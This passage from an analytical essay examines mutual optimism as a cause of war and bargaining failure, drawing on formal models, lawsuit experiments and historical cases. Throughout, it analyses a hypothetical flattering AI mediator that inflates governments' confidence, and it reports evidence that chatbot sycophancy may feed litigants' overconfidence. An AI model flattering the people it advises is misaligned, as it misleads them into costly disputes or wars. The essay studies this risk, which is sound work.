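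Their example has no uncertainty. Two states are equally likely to win a war, and each would suffer losses worth a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.25 to each. The proposed settlement gives the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the second would rather fight. In Fey and Ramsay's framework, however, if the first state chooses to negotiate, the second must accept 0.2. War is avoided only because the rules don't let the second state start one.

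Slantchev and Tarar think the comparison with trade misled Fey and Ramsay. Someone who dislikes a bet can refuse it and nothing changes, whereas a state can attack a neighbour that refuses to fight. A bettor with good private information wants to look ignorant so that others will take the bet. In a crisis, however, every state wants to look strong, so a show of willingness to fight may be a bluff. The inference that stops Alice and Bob from playing is therefore much less reliable between governments.

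Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”*, show that a simple version of the no-war result doesn't depend on beliefs. Suppose a state doesn't know whether its rival would fight or give way. If the rival would give way, standing firm and negotiating lead to the same settlement, because the terms don't depend on who asked for them. The choice matters only if the rival would fight, which means the rival prefers war to the settlement. Since war wastes resources, the first state must then prefer the settlement. So it negotiates, however confident it is that the rival would give way.

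The result also fails if standing firm brings even a slight advantage. Suppose a state gets an extra 0.02 of the prize when its rival is the one to ask for talks, and war would leave it 0.2 worse off than a settlement. It should then stand firm whenever it puts the chance that the rival will fight below about 9 percent, and this will sometimes lead to war.

Fey and Ramsay made this assumption to isolate mutual optimism as a cause of war. If one side wants to settle on the eve of war and can't, they say, something else is to blame, such as the order in which the sides make offers. This approach is sensible, but it defines the cause very narrowly. A flattering mediator would matter if it made war more likely, even if the war didn't fit that definition, and governments that prefer war to the terms on offer can usually start one.

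### A gamble on a weak rival

In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, a state S is satisfied with the current division of a prize and its rival D is not. S makes one offer, which D can accept or answer with war. D knows whether it is strong or weak. It would win a war with probability ph if strong and pw if weak. S knows only that D is strong with probability q. War costs the two sides cS and cD.

S has two sensible choices. It can offer ph − cD, which is as much as a strong D expects from fighting, so D accepts whether it is strong or weak. Or it can offer pw − cD, which only a weak D accepts. Compared with the generous offer, the low one saves S an amount ph − pw if D is weak and loses it cD + cS if D is strong. So S makes the low offer when q is below

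k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS)

Suppose a strong D would win with probability 0.7 and a weak D with probability 0.4, and that war would cost each side 0.1. Then k is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. The generous offer gives D 0.6 of the prize and leaves S with 0.4. The low offer gives D 0.3, so S keeps 0.7 if D accepts. Only a strong D would reject the low offer, and war against a strong D is worth 0.2 to S.

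| Chance that D is strong, as S believes | S expects from the generous offer | S expects from the low offer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.35 | generous offer, peace |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | S is indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | low offer, war if D is strong |

Now suppose the true chance that D is strong is 0.7. With an honest mediator, S makes the generous offer and there is no war. If the mediator tells S that the chance is 0.5 and S believes it, S makes the low offer, and war follows 70 percent of the time. In this model, "you are strong" and "they will yield" both mean that D is probably weak.

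The flattery is small. It raises S's estimate of its own chance of winning from 39 to 45 percent, and S still expects to lose. The mediator also doesn't need to say anything to D. As in Fearon's model, S overreaches even though the bargaining range isn't empty. (A strong D gives itself 70 percent, so the optimism gap is 0.15, which is less than the costs of conflict, 0.2.)

The effect is also abrupt. If the mediator had lowered S's estimate from 0.9 to only 0.7, S would have made the same generous offer. But the full risk of war appears as soon as the estimate falls below 0.6.

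Slantchev and Tarar present the model as proof that mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. In *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) object that the proof is circular. Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when q is below k, which is exactly when S makes the risky offer, so the link between optimism and war follows from the definition. Fey and Ramsay also show that if S has even a tiny amount of private information, war and mutual optimism in this sense no longer always occur together.

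They also point out that, below the threshold, war becomes rarer as S becomes more optimistic. In the model, q is both S's belief about the chance that D is strong and how often D really is strong, so a state that puts that chance at 0.1 makes a low offer and fights only one time in ten. These objections are fair, and they weaken the model as a general theory of optimism and war. But the last one doesn't apply to a flattered state, because flattery changes what S believes without changing how likely D is to be strong. If the mediator puts the chance at 0.1 when it is really 0.7, S still makes the low offer, and the risk of war is 70 percent.

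In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay had already dismissed wars of this kind. When D rejects the low offer, S learns that D is strong and would like to make a better offer, but it goes to war because the model allows only one. Slantchev and Tarar answer by adding a third type of D. Suppose D would win with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on its type, and war still lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. S thinks there is a 30 percent chance that D is the strongest type and a 33 percent chance that it is the middle type. S starts with an offer that only the weakest type accepts. If D refuses, S raises its estimate that D is the strongest type to 47 percent. If S could then make a second offer, it would make a middling one, which the strongest type would also refuse.

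More chances to revise an offer would presumably still prevent some wars. But Slantchev and Tarar show that unlimited chances lead to an absurd result. If S could always stop a war by reopening the talks, it would never need to concede anything, and D would have to accept the existing division forever.

### Wars that either side can start

*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) drops the assumption that both sides must agree to fight, which reverses the logic of the dice game. In that game, Alice's answer mattered only if Bob was willing to play, which was bad news about his die. If either country can start a war alone, a leader's decision matters only if the rival has chosen peace, since otherwise there will be a war anyway. A rival that has chosen peace may well be weak, which gives the leader a reason to attack.

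In one of their examples, two countries each hold half of a resource worth 1. Each has a two-thirds chance of being sound and a one-third chance of having a hidden vulnerability, and each knows only its own condition. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65 percent of the time, and all other match-ups are even. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, whoever wins. A sound country that knows nothing more about its rival has a 55 percent chance of winning, so it expects 0.45 from war and gets 0.5 from peace. A vulnerable country expects even less from war. Neither is optimistic enough to prefer war, and peace is one equilibrium.

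In a second equilibrium, every sound country attacks. Each reasons that a rival that isn't attacking must be vulnerable, which makes an attack worth 0.55. War then breaks out unless both countries are vulnerable, so it happens eight times out of nine, even though neither side was optimistic to begin with.

Optimism still matters in these games, but one side's optimism is enough to create a risk of war. Fey and Ramsay prove that, in equilibria where countries don't choose at random, some risk of war is unavoidable exactly when at least one country, in at least one possible situation, expects more from war than from peace. Mutual optimism is never necessary, because if war happens at all in such an equilibrium, it also happens in some situations where at most one country is optimistic. In another of their examples, two optimistic countries stay at peace. Each has the advantage only over a kind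 of rival that would have attacked anyway, so its optimism doesn't affect its decision.

A mediator that flattered only one government could therefore create a risk of war where there had been none. Telling a government that its rival will yield could also shift the two countries from the peaceful equilibrium to the other one, if the government takes the message to mean that its rival has something to hide.

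### Rivals who start from different beliefs

Like Yildiz, some political scientists drop the assumption of a common prior. In 2004, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam published a model in which two nations start with different views about who would win a war fought to the finish. They argued that under a common prior, two countries that see the same evidence would have to believe the same thing, and that real countries don't.

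*The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay, 2005) shows that the same news can drive two rational countries' estimates apart if they knew different things beforehand. In one example, two countries both put A's chance of beating B at one-third. Both then learn that a certain scenario in which A would have lost is false. A had already ruled it out, so A's estimate stays at one-third, but B's estimate of A's chances rises to one-half.

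Their larger complaint was that different priors explain very little. Education, culture and experience all count as information, and it is hard to see what else could make priors differ. In their view, saying that nations fight because they have different priors is close to saying that they fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, replied that their own approach was useful for the problem they had set out to study, which was how rational actors who disagree might settle their differences during a war.

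This dispute may be smaller than it seems. In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay proved that any model with rational leaders and different priors can be rewritten as one with a common prior and leaders who process information badly, and vice versa. They called the choice largely a matter of taste, though they preferred the version that specifies where the disagreement comes from. A flattering mediator would at least address that concern, since it would be an identifiable source of the disagreement.

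### Finding out in private

So far, each side has had its private information from the start. In *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), a state decides whether to acquire it. One side, the proposer, makes a single offer to the other, the receiver. Before the offer, the receiver can spend resources to learn its own strength, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests. The proposer can't see whether the receiver has done so.

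Suppose the receiver's chance of winning a war could be anything from 35 to 65 percent, neither side knows more than this, and war would cost each of them a tenth of the prize. If finding out its actual chance would cost the receiver more than about 3.8 percent of the prize, it doesn't do so. It expects 0.4 of the prize from a war, the proposer offers exactly that, and there is peace. If finding out costs less than about 1.7 percent, the receiver always does it. By Gibilisco and colleagues' equations, the proposer then offers 0.45, and the receiver fights if it learns that it can expect more than that from a war, which happens a third of the time.

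The risk of war is highest between these two costs. As the cost of finding out rises towards 3.8 percent, the receiver investigates a little less often, but the proposer's offer falls from 0.45 towards 0.40. The net effect is that the risk of war rises to about 43 percent, then drops to zero when the receiver stops investigating. The offer falls because the receiver has to remain undecided about whether to investigate. As investigating becomes more expensive, it must also become more useful, and it is most useful when the offer is so close to the expected value of war that new information could change whether the receiver accepts it.

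When the initial uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, private learning can prevent wars. The proposer is then tempted to make a stingy offer that an uninformed receiver would reject, but a receiver will accept it if it has learned that it is weak. Greater uncertainty can make peace more likely if the cost of learning is moderate and the uncertainty is mostly about what war would cost the receiver and only slightly about who would win.

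In this model the receiver only ever learns the truth, so an accurate private assessment can start a war that would not have happened if both sides had remained ignorant. A mediator that advised only one government in private therefore wouldn't necessarily be safe, even if it were honest rather than flattering. An AI adviser presumably makes such assessments easier to get, but the model doesn't settle whether that is generally good or bad for peace.

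### What flattery has to break

Fey and Ramsay count what leaders hear from their advisers as private information, so their framework covers a mediator's praise. How much a message should change a leader's mind depends on what the mediator would have said if the facts had been different. Suppose a mediator tells every government that its rival is probably weak. A government that knows the mediator says this to everyone learns nothing from hearing it. In the example with a threshold of 0.6, S would still put the chance of a strong rival at 0.7, so it would make the generous offer and there would be peace.

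A government that is sure the mediator is honest has ruled out the true situation, in which the mediator tells every side the same thing. It is deluded in Fey and Ramsay's technical sense, so neither of their theorems applies to it. Its reasoning may be faultless apart from this one false belief about the mediator.

Most governments would probably be somewhere in between, and a little suspicion doesn't help much. Suppose an honest mediator always identifies the rival correctly, a flattering one always says "weak", and S thinks each kind of mediator is equally likely. Out of 100 cases, the rival is weak in 30, and S hears "weak" in all of them. The rival is strong in the other 70, and S hears "weak" in the 35 where the mediator is a flatterer. So when S hears "weak", it should put the chance of a strong rival at 35 out of 65, or 54 percent. That is below the threshold, so S makes the low offer.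 To stay with the generous offer, S would have to think the mediator at least 64 percent likely to be a flatterer. Experiments could test whether people are that suspicious of AI advisers.

In private sessions, S can't hear the mediator praise its rival in the same terms, but it could guess that a system that flatters it also flatters others. S would then have to discount the praise it receives as well as the praise its rival receives. A government that suspects the mediator of flattering only its rival will attribute the rival's firmness to that praise rather than to real strength, and will have less reason to back down than if there had been no mediator.

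The dice game also suggests that the mediator does more harm by telling a government "they will yield" than by exaggerating its strength. Suppose Alice has rolled a 3 and the mediator convinces her that it is a 6. If she thinks Bob knows his own die and reasons well, she should still decline, because a willing Bob must have a 6 as well. To play, she also needs another explanation for Bob's willingness, and "they will yield" provides one by implying that he is bluffing. A government that believes this about its rival will no longer treat the rival's resolve as a warning.

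Even if one government sees through the flattery, the two can still go to war. Suppose D is weak and S knows it, but the mediator has convinced D that it is strong. D insists on 0.6, which would leave S with 0.4. S has a 60 percent chance of winning and expects 0.5 from a war after costs, so it prefers to fight. S could tell D the truth, but D has little reason to believe it, because S would call D weak whether or not it was.

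## What do lawsuits and bargaining experiments show?

The models leave open whether real people with the same facts arrive at inflated estimates, and whether this makes them miss deals. Lawsuits are a good place to test both, because a court puts a number on the outcome that researchers can compare with what each side expected. Courts also enforce settlements, which removes most of the commitment problems that complicate the study of war.

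### The motorcycle case

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments with one simulated lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. They gave both players the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each player knew that the other had them too. A judge who read the same file had awarded the motorcyclist $30,560, but the players didn't know this figure.

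Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the procedure. Before negotiating, each player guessed the judge's award and wrote down what a neutral outsider would consider a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a dollar, so the players had a reason to be honest. They then had half an hour to settle, in six rounds of sealed bids. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each player paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. After a sixth failure the judge's award applied. By then the two had lost $50,000 in fees between them, half of the sum in dispute. (They played for small change, with each $10,000 worth one real dollar.)

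In the first version, which Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1993, the plaintiffs' guesses at the award were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', and their ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 higher. Psychologists call this tendency to read evidence in one's own favour self-serving bias.

In the motorcycle case the average gap is about 15 percent of the stake, so a flattering adviser would be adding to a gap that already exists. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, by contrast, explained trials without any bias. In their account, each side's estimate contains random error, and a case goes to trial when the errors happen to make both sides hopeful. The river valley example also assumed no bias before any flattery, with its bell curve centred on a gap of zero.

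A larger gap also went with more impasses. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 49 pairs of business students argue the case. In the 39 pairs that settled, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562. In the ten that didn't, the difference was $41,800. (About half the pairs had first listed the weaknesses of their own case, and only one of the ten impasses came from that half.)

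This doesn't yet prove that the bias causes the impasse, because stubbornness might make a person both guess high and bargain hard.

### Learning one's role before or after reading

To rule this out, Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when people learned their roles, as *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports. Some pairs learned who would be the motorcyclist and who the driver before they opened the file. The others learned only after they had read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair.

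Pairs settled 72 percent of the time when players learned their roles before reading, and 94 percent of the time when they learned them afterwards. Players' guesses and judgments of fairness differed by role only when they knew their roles while reading.

This is the strongest evidence that the bias causes impasses, because the researchers changed only whether people read the evidence as a party to the dispute or as an outsider. By the time the bidding began, every player had a role and the same money at stake, and had read the same 27 pages. Stubborn people were as likely to end up in one group as in the other.

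The experiment also bears on whether rational rivals would recognize their own optimism. In the dice game, Alice should consider what Bob has seen. In the experiment, neither player had secret evidence about the accident, and both knew it, so two rational players with a common prior should have guessed the same award. Many pairs disagreed anyway and lost money as a result.

The timing of the roles seems to have mattered mainly because it changed how people read the file. People who know their role from the start may also become more attached to winning, but Autor notes that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for the differences in perception.

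The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success, partly because the data supported the mechanism. Players weighed the legal arguments in their own favour, and this bias fully accounted for the drop in settlements. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than the original estimate of 22 percentage points.

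### Why didn't the fees force a deal?

In the river valley example, a deal is possible when the optimism gap is smaller than the costs of conflict. By that rule, most of the pairs that failed to settle should have had room for a deal at the start. Their gap averaged $41,800, and a complete failure would cost them $50,000 in fees, which left an average bargaining range of $8,200.

The fees came in instalments, though. After one failed round, the pair had lost $10,000, and settling could save at most $40,000 more. That is less than the average gap of $41,800, so the algebra predicts an impasse for the average pair from then on. By the sixth round, no fees were left to save, so even a tiny gap ruled out a deal.

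Players may have wasted the first round because each expected the other to give way. If so, the mediator's message that "they will yield" could do its damage early, by encouraging a delay that uses up the savings needed for a deal.

Other results fit the algebra less well. In 1993, Loewenstein and colleagues varied the legal fees and found no significant effect on how often people settled. Linda Stanley and Don Coursey had found in 1990 that raising the cost of a trial didn't increase settlements in a much more abstract game, where the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the "trial." Letting players look at more chips beforehand did increase settlements, as one would expect if better information brings estimates together.

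Beliefs about fairness may also help explain why bargaining fails. In the 1993 experiment, the gap between the players' ideas of a fair settlement predicted impasse slightly better than the gap between their guesses about the judge's decision. Someone who feels entitled to $50,000 may refuse $30,000 even when refusing would lose them money. The expected losses from conflict therefore deter it less reliably than their size suggests. A flattering mediator could also do harm by telling each government that its claim to the valley is just.

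### Do professionals do better?

Students playing for a few dollars might be more careless than lawyers and union negotiators. The evidence on professionals is harder to interpret, but most of it supports the same conclusion.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading American law schools. The students worked on a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one arguing for the government, one arguing for the accused trader and one acting as the judge. An essentially arbitrary procedure assigned the roles. Afterwards the students predicted how the Supreme Court would rule.

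More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, and more than four-fifths of those who had argued against it predicted that it would lose. The predictions of students who played judges fell in between. In most semesters, the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Spamann reminded some of them that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference.

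Researchers can detect this bias without knowing the right answer. If the two groups differ only in the side they argued, they should make the same predictions on average, and if they don't, at least one group is wrong. An auditor can check a mediator the same way, by comparing its private sessions with the two sides.

Practising lawyers are harder to study because nobody assigns them cases at random. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found in 2010 that lawyers' predictions about their cases favoured their own side. But as Spamann notes, lawyers partly choose which side to work for, and a lawyer who takes only cases that look strong may be optimistic without being biased by the role.

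Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang surveyed teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, asking each side which other school districts were a fair comparison when setting pay. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) presents the results as evidence of the same bias outside the laboratory, and the survey linked the bias to failed negotiations. Autor cautions that the negotiators may have answered strategically, and that some third factor could have produced both the disagreement and the strikes.

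Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman also found such biases in experienced negotiators, according to Yildiz. Experience may not help, Babcock and colleagues explain, because a person would have to go to trial many times and keep getting less than expected to discover the bias. Even then, the person might blame unfair judges. Telling people about the bias didn't help either. They expected their opponents to have it but thought they were immune themselves.

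### Optimism or secrets?

Lawsuits can be slow and expensive. Princeton University spent more than $40 million on lawyers before it settled with the Robertson family in 2008. Yasutora Watanabe studied a large set of malpractice insurance cases in which settlements came after an average delay of 1.7 years. Watanabe explained such delays with a model of optimists who wait to persuade each other, as in Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade*.

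The delay alone can't confirm that explanation. A patient's refusal of a decent offer looks the same to an outsider whether the patient is overconfident or knows something about the operation that the insurer doesn't.

Yildiz points out one difference between private information and optimism as causes of delay. In models of private information, delay is only a possibility, and usually some type of party settles at once. In Yildiz's models of optimism, both sides can know from the beginning that they will wait. Trial results should differ too. People who hold out because they know something should do well in court on average, while people who are merely optimistic should be disappointed. That test is imperfect, because a few surprising verdicts can hurt someone whose forecast was reasonable.

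Final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must pick one side's offer, has a high settlement rate, perhaps because the rule leads the parties to moderate their own offers. Even if so, Farber and Bazerman's main point stands, since optimism alone would not explain the pattern. Predicting which disputes will fail to settle requires knowing the rules for ending them as well as how optimistic the two sides are.

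Laboratory tasks may make agreement look too easy. In *Negotiation Impasses*, Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) reviewed the tasks that researchers use and concluded that these tasks push negotiators towards agreement. The impasse rate in an experiment is therefore a poor guide to the rate in real disputes, even if the difference in rates between two groups in the experiment is informative.

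### Litigants who ask a chatbot

Many people now take their disputes to an AI adviser before seeing a lawyer, or instead of seeing one. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases in the United States, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.94 percent afterwards. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found nearly the same rise in more than 4.5 million cases.

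Cases with lawyers fell by only about 3 percent while cases without them rose by 55 percent, so many of the additional cases probably would not have been filed before. Some may be good claims that people couldn't previously afford to bring, and others may be weak claims that looked strong after a conversation with a chatbot.

Cohen-Sasson searched the text of complaints for signs of AI drafting. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints with strong signs, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law but didn't win more often, and they were more likely to come from first-time filers. Cohen-Sasson suggests that overconfidence, reinforced by the chatbots' sycophancy, may be one reason. However, the data don't show who used a chatbot or what it told them, and people with weak cases may be more likely to use one because no lawyer would take their case.

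Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports attorneys' complaints that AI gives their clients unrealistic expectations and makes them doubt their own lawyers, which makes cases harder to resolve. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, has seen people without lawyers get bad settlement advice from ChatGPT. One had slipped and fallen in a store and asked for $700,000, which Goddard considered far more than the case was worth. These are the impressions of people who see the difficult cases, and they would be much less likely to remember a client whom a chatbot had talked into a sensible settlement.

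Some evidence suggests that models behave as the lawyers describe. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated legal consultations, found that models can adopt the client's version of events without checking it and then use real legal knowledge to build a case on it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are the least able to notice such an error, especially when it agrees with a theory they already had.

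eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports Shah and Levy's finding that about 20 percent of self-represented cases settled before AI and about 23 percent have settled since. If chatbots were making large numbers of plaintiffs too optimistic, we would expect the settlement rate to have fallen, so this is the best evidence against the idea that flattery is already blocking deals on a large scale.

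This evidence isn't decisive, because the cases have also changed. AI makes it cheap for a plaintiff to keep filing documents, while the defendant has to pay a lawyer to answer them. The defendant therefore saves more by settling, which could hide any drop in settlements caused by greater optimism. In a proper test, researchers would ask both sides to forecast the outcome before and after consulting a chatbot, and then record whether they settled.

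### From litigants to governments

Some of this evidence should apply to states. In the 1997 experiment, the pairs that hadn't listed their weaknesses disagreed about the award by an average of $21,783, or about 22 percent of the stake. Two governments that disagreed this much about the river valley couldn't reach a deal if war would cost them 20 percent of its value, even without an AI mediator. The comparison is rough because the experiment measured dollars rather than odds of victory, but the experiment shows that gaps this large can arise within half an hour.

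Governments may be even more prone to overoptimism than litigants. A government fights far fewer wars than a busy lawyer has trials, so it has fewer chances to learn that its forecasts are too hopeful. A military balance is also more complicated than a traffic accident, and Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that complex background information made negotiators' judgments of fairness more biased. In their experiments, more biased negotiators also had longer strikes.

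On the other hand, a government usually has many advisers, and some of them have the job of pointing out what could go wrong. It also has secrets, which the motorcycle case was designed to exclude, so a government that refuses to settle may know something its rival doesn't. And confidence might make an army fight harder, but a litigant's confidence can't change what the judge has already decided.

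Courts also protect a deal after the parties have made it. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* describes a woman who settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and later had doubts about the terms. Her lawyer explained that she had signed away any further claims and that the case couldn't be reopened. She went back to court anyway with many filings, and Nippon sued OpenAI. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* reports that Nippon accuses ChatGPT of advising her, writing her briefs and interfering with the settlement. Nippon has yet to prove this, but it could ask a judge to hold her to the agreement. If a government has second thoughts about a border treaty because an adviser told it that it could have got more, its rival usually has no judge who can hold it to the treaty.

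## Have wars been caused by mutual optimism and by advisers who flatter?

Wars are harder to study than lawsuits because no judge announces afterwards what the odds were, and leaders rarely write down their chance of winning as a percentage before they attack. Most of the evidence is what leaders said and did in the weeks before the fighting began.

### 1914

The First World War is the standard example of mutual optimism. American Heritage quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, who write that almost every decision maker in 1914 predicted that his own side would win quickly and easily. They don't think missing information can explain this. They add that there are optimistic generals before every war, usually on both sides.

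In *Causes of War*, Van Evera surveys thirty wars, from the Peloponnesian War to the Gulf War of 1991, and argues that false optimism is nearly necessary for war. Most losers would have settled on the winner's terms if they had foreseen the result, and many winners would not have fought if they had foreseen their losses. Some governments expect to lose and fight anyway, for honour or to distract an angry public, but Van Evera considers such wars rare.

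False hope also makes governments bolder in crises that nobody intends to turn into wars. Van Evera describes a government that thinks its rival is too weak to fight and knows it. The government enters the crisis expecting a concession, dismisses the rival's threats as bluff and keeps pushing until fighting starts. A government that believed the river valley mediator's "they will yield" could make the same mistake.

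*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs, 2020) gives a less uniform picture of 1914. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, which was certain to bring on a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. The logic of the dice game implies that the news should have worried the Germans.

Debs answers that a country may be ready to fight because it has good information about the balance of power, or because it cares so much about the issue that it will fight even if it expects to lose. Suppose a rival is as likely to be strong as weak. If only strong rivals fight, a rival that mobilises must be strong. If half of the weak ones would fight too, 75 out of 100 rivals mobilise and 50 of those are strong, so the chance that a rival that mobilises is strong is only two in three. Mobilisation is then a weaker warning, and two rational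 governments can remain optimistic while watching each other prepare.

Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence and preferred war because of their resolve. If so, the claim that nearly everyone in 1914 expected an easy victory is too sweeping. Debs also points out that leaders have reasons to predict a quick victory in public whatever they believe, since doing so preserves their honour and motivates the troops. Confident speeches from the summer of 1914 therefore make the speakers seem more optimistic than they were.

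Other forces besides optimism were pushing Europe towards war. Van Evera also lists 1914 among the wars that a real or imagined advantage in moving first may have caused, and he uses it as his main test of the idea that war is more likely when conquest looks easy. These causes overlap with optimism, because if generals on both sides believe that attackers usually win, each side can expect to win by attacking.

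### The missing peaceful crises

All thirty entries on Van Evera's list are wars. To tell whether optimism makes war more likely, we also need to know how common it is in crises that end peacefully.

A historian who studies only wars can't tell whether optimism made them more likely, because that also depends on how often leaders were too hopeful in crises that ended peacefully. Suppose that 100 crises produce 20 wars, and that leaders on both sides were too hopeful before 18 of the wars. If they were also too hopeful in 72 of the 80 peaceful crises, optimism made no difference, because one crisis in five led to war with or without it. If they were too hopeful in only 24 of the 80, the risk of war was 43 percent with optimism and about 3 percent without it.

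Van Evera thinks false optimism is the only one of the five dangers he studies that isn't rare. A condition that is nearly always present may raise the risk of war everywhere, but it can't explain much about why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't.

Hindsight can also easily lead historians to mistake bad luck or desperation for optimism. A state that knew it had a 30 percent chance of winning, and fought because it hated the alternative, will look deluded once it has lost.

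*American Heritage* describes a contrasting case, in which British and French generals badly underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939, and their statesmen were eager to listen. The theory predicts that pessimists will concede, and Britain and France did so over the Rhineland in 1936 and Czechoslovakia in 1938. The delay probably made the war that came in 1939 worse, so avoiding a particular war isn't always a success. This is a single case, though, and a critic picked it because it was awkward for Kahneman and Renshon.

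### Three attempts at a better test

An experiment can observe people who keep the peace as well as people who attack. In one that Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and their colleagues published in 2006, about 200 people played a computer game in pairs, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before they began, the players predicted how they would rank among all the participants. On average they expected to do better than was possible for the group as a whole. The players who rated themselves highest were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks, and they did no better in the game than the others.

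This result answers the objection about selection because the data include the peaceful players. It doesn't show that confidence caused the attacks. Men were both more overconfident and more aggressive than women, so some other difference between players could explain both their confidence and their attacks. Unlike the motorcycle experiment, this one didn't manipulate confidence. The players also predicted their rank among everyone taking part, not whether they would beat the rival they faced.

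Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied mutual optimism in diplomatic history. They could not measure past leaders' confidence directly, so they used secret alliances, which historians now know about. A government with a secret ally has good reason to rate its chances higher than its rival does. Suppose two states look evenly matched, but one has a hidden ally that raises its real chances of winning to 60 percent. That state puts its chances at 60 percent while its rival still puts its own at 50, so the two estimates add up to 110 percent, a gap of 0.1. If both have such an ally, each believes 60 percent and the gap is 0.2. Bas and Schub compared pairs of states over many years, including years without conflict, and found that conflict was more likely when secret alliances gave both sides reason for optimism.

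Secret alliances are a clever measure because they don't rely on anyone's speeches. But governments may look for secret allies because they already expect trouble, so the alliance may be a result of the coming conflict rather than a cause. The test also concerns optimism based on real private information. A flattering adviser creates confidence without any such information, and the historical association doesn't show whether that has the same effect.

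David Lindsey studied every British naval battle between squadrons from 1650 to 1833, a setting where both the fights and the chances to avoid them are visible. Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019) reproduces the study's abstract. In the age of sail, an admiral who didn't like the odds could often sail away. In some battles either side could have left, while in others only one could, and the other had to fight.

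If a squadron of twenty ships meets a trapped squadron of fifteen, the larger one attacks and usually wins, so an observer can predict the result by counting ships. If the fifteen could leave but stay to fight, their admiral probably has some reason for confidence that an observer can't see by counting ships, such as better crews. Observable strength should then be a much poorer guide to who wins, and Lindsey found that measures of strength did predict the outcome substantially less well when both sides had been free to leave.

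This is good evidence that fights by mutual choice happen when both commanders privately think their chances are good, though not that they were foolish to think so. An admiral who could leave was in Alice's position in the dice game. Admirals still fought, but they had motives that Alice lacks. In 1757, for example, the Royal Navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost against the French. Lindsey's admirals also weren't bargaining, so the study is relevant to who chooses to fight, not to why talks break down.

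Together, the tests make it more likely that the link between optimism and fighting is real. None measures how much of the world's warfare optimism accounts for, and none includes an adviser.

### Saddam Hussein's officials

Saddam Hussein is probably the best-documented case of a leader whose subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. After the American-led invasion of 2003, researchers read captured Iraqi records and questioned his officials. They found that Saddam had come to believe that the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait, had turned out modestly well for Iraq. He misjudged his own forces, partly because he required his subordinates to flatter him. He also counted on France and Russia to hold the Americans back.

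Saddam took the American preparations less seriously than they deserved, even though Washington had been clear about its intentions. The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam* points out that American troops were massing on Iraq's borders and that the press had published accurate accounts of the American plans.

He also chose his commanders for their loyalty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions* describes how this kept him in power but left his armed forces almost useless against a competent foreign enemy. Barzan Abdel Ghafur commanded the Special Republican Guard, Iraq's most elite force, and his colleagues openly mocked his abilities after the war. Coalition planners had assumed that more senior Iraqi officers were more capable. Saddam's preference for loyal men therefore made him too confident and his enemies somewhat less confident than they should have been. In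 the algebra for the river valley, such opposite errors partly cancel.

The Americans correctly expected to win the invasion, but they were too optimistic about the costs of the war. The political scientist David Lake argues on the blog Duck of Minerva that the Bush administration utterly failed to estimate these costs accurately, and above all failed to consider what governing Iraq afterwards would cost. Underestimating the costs of war also narrows the bargaining range. So both governments were too hopeful, although they didn't disagree much about who would win a battle.

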